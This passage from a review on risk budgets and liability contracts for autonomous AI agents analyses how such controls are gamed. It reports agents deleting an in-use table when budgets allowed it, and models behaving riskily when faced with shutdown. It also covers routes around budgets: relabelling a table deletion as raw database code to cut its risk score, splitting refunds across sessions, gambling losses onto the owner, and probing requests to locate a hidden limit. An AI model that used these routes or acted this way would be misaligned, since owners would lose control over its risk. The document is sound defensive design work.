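Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives an example with $1,000 of refunds. In each session the first $100 is free and the operator pays 50 cents for every dollar after that, so an operator who splits the refunds evenly over ten sessions pays nothing. Chen proposes adding up all the sessions under common control and charging half the total, or $500. Dropping the free $100 accounts for $50 of that increase, since refunding everything in one session would have cost $450 under the old formula.

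Under the accompanying theorem, no way of routing the refunds can lower the total charge. This follows almost immediately from the assumption that the contract can trace every session, label and proxy back to the same owner, but the tracing is the hard part. For a coding agent, the owner could attach the balance to the production database and to a fixed period, such as a month. Every session or sub-agent requesting access would then draw on the same balance. The sessions would also compete for it, so the owner would need reservations for them as well.

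Labels are harder to control. In Chen's tests, a command to delete a table counted as 1,000 units of risk under its own name. The same command counted as only 230 when sent as raw database code through a general-purpose tool. That fitted within the budget of 500, so the deletion went ahead. Chen closes this gap with fixed rules that check the code before assigning it a risk value, but they cover only the patterns in the test. A coding agent can write a program that deletes tables in some other way, so it would be safer to enforce the budget deduction at the database.

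Chen also considers malformed requests, which one model, Kimi-K2.5, produced about 36% of the time in the larger of two tests. If the contract treats these requests as safe and doesn't charge for them, an operator could prefer an unreliable model to avoid charges. Chen finds this incentive in 45 of 48 combinations of assumed business values. But it exists only when the charge exceeds the value of a successful action plus the cost of a failed one. In those cases the reliable model loses money too, so an operator who had the option would use neither model.

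### Behaviour close to a limit

An agent may also choose differently when it knows it is close to a limit. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study an agent whose budget rises with gains and falls with losses, and which has to stop when the budget reaches zero. They prove that such an agent ignores the limit when its budget is large. When its budget is small, the agent tends to play safe if it has a long future, to keep going, and to gamble if little time is left, because it can't lose more than it has.

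A coin game illustrates this. A player starts with $1. A silver coin always pays $1, while a gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. A player who runs out of money must stop but owes nothing. Over three rounds, starting with gold gives an expected final balance of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. Over ten rounds, silver is the better start.

The gamble benefits the player at the expense of whoever has to cover the losses. If the owner pays the full $10 each time, the player's best strategy over three rounds leaves the owner with $1.25 on average, while three silver flips would leave $4. A larger penalty for losing wouldn't help, because the player never pays more than the balance. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the owner has to reward actions that can't lead to the bad outcome.

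They also gave the game to five language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 chose gold when the game had three rounds and silver when it had ten. When told to answer quickly, these three models chose silver in the three-round game too. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason at length before answering, always chose silver.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues present these results as qualitative, and they are weak evidence that being near a limit changes a model's attitude to risk. The prompt told the models to maximise expected returns, and gold is the correct answer over three rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro also calculates losses inconsistently, counting only the player's $1 as lost in the short game but the full $10 in the long one. With the second method, it would have chosen silver both times.

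Two other studies put agents under threat instead of giving them a budget. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents had to cross a lethal zone to fetch a treasure. GPT-4o agents often stopped or turned back, while Gemini and Claude agents kept going. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) tested models on 1,000 cases and found that they may behave riskily when faced with shutdown. Both studies suggest that the response to a threat varies with the model and the situation, so a designer can't assume that a low balance makes an agent careful.

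A risk ledger removes the main reason to gamble in the coin game, which is that a player with $1 can stake $10. A ledger that deducts an upper bound in advance would block that bet. Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety deducts the harm afterwards, so it leaves more room for such bets. But with any ledger, unused budget becomes worthless to the agent at the end of the episode. If the coding agent can see that it has 0.3% left and only the deployment to do, it has little reason to spend time reducing the deployment's risk below 0.3%.

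The designer could hide the remaining budget from the agent and let it submit a whole operation for approval, such as the migration together with its rollback. The agent then learns before starting whether the operation fits within the budget, but not how much would be left over. Repeated requests would still reveal roughly where the limit is.

### Does a budget invite spending?

One objection to risk budgets is that an optimiser uses whatever it is allowed, so a 1% limit in practice means a 1% risk. Huang and colleagues' driving planner did use its full budget, for very little gain. In Chen's database tests, 360 recorded runs caused no loss under budgets of up to 5,250 units. At 6,500 units, just enough for the most destructive action, 53% of the runs included that action, and the average loss was about 88% of the loss with no limit.

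Some of this depends on the agent. When Chen ran live models with the larger budget, which allowed them to delete a table that was still in use, two GPT models deleted it in all five runs and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two.

How a designer presents the budget may also matter. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) shows an agent its used and remaining tool calls each round and tells it to "make the best use of the available resources". That advice is sensible for searches, which are meant to be used, but an agent that treated its risk budget the same way would look for ways to spend it.

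The budget is only a ceiling, so the owner can answer this objection by also penalising each unit of risk below it. Lamb and colleagues compared ceilings with per-unit penalties for steps, tokens and calls. The training methods that did best on their main measures penalised only overspending, so agents can learn to respect a ceiling without a penalty on each unit. But these tests gave no credit for unused budget, and the whole benefit of a per-unit penalty on risk comes from the budget left unused.

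Suppose the coding agent's owner values avoiding a violation at 10,000 units of checking, and the agent uses that value alongside the 1% ceiling. Each change then gets a risk of 0.01% and each grave action 0.05%, for a total of 0.32%. Checking rises from 234 units to 271, and more than two thirds of the budget goes unused. The ceiling still protects the owner if the value is set too low. At a value of 1,000, for example, the agent would choose a total risk of 3.2%, but the ceiling would limit it to 1%.
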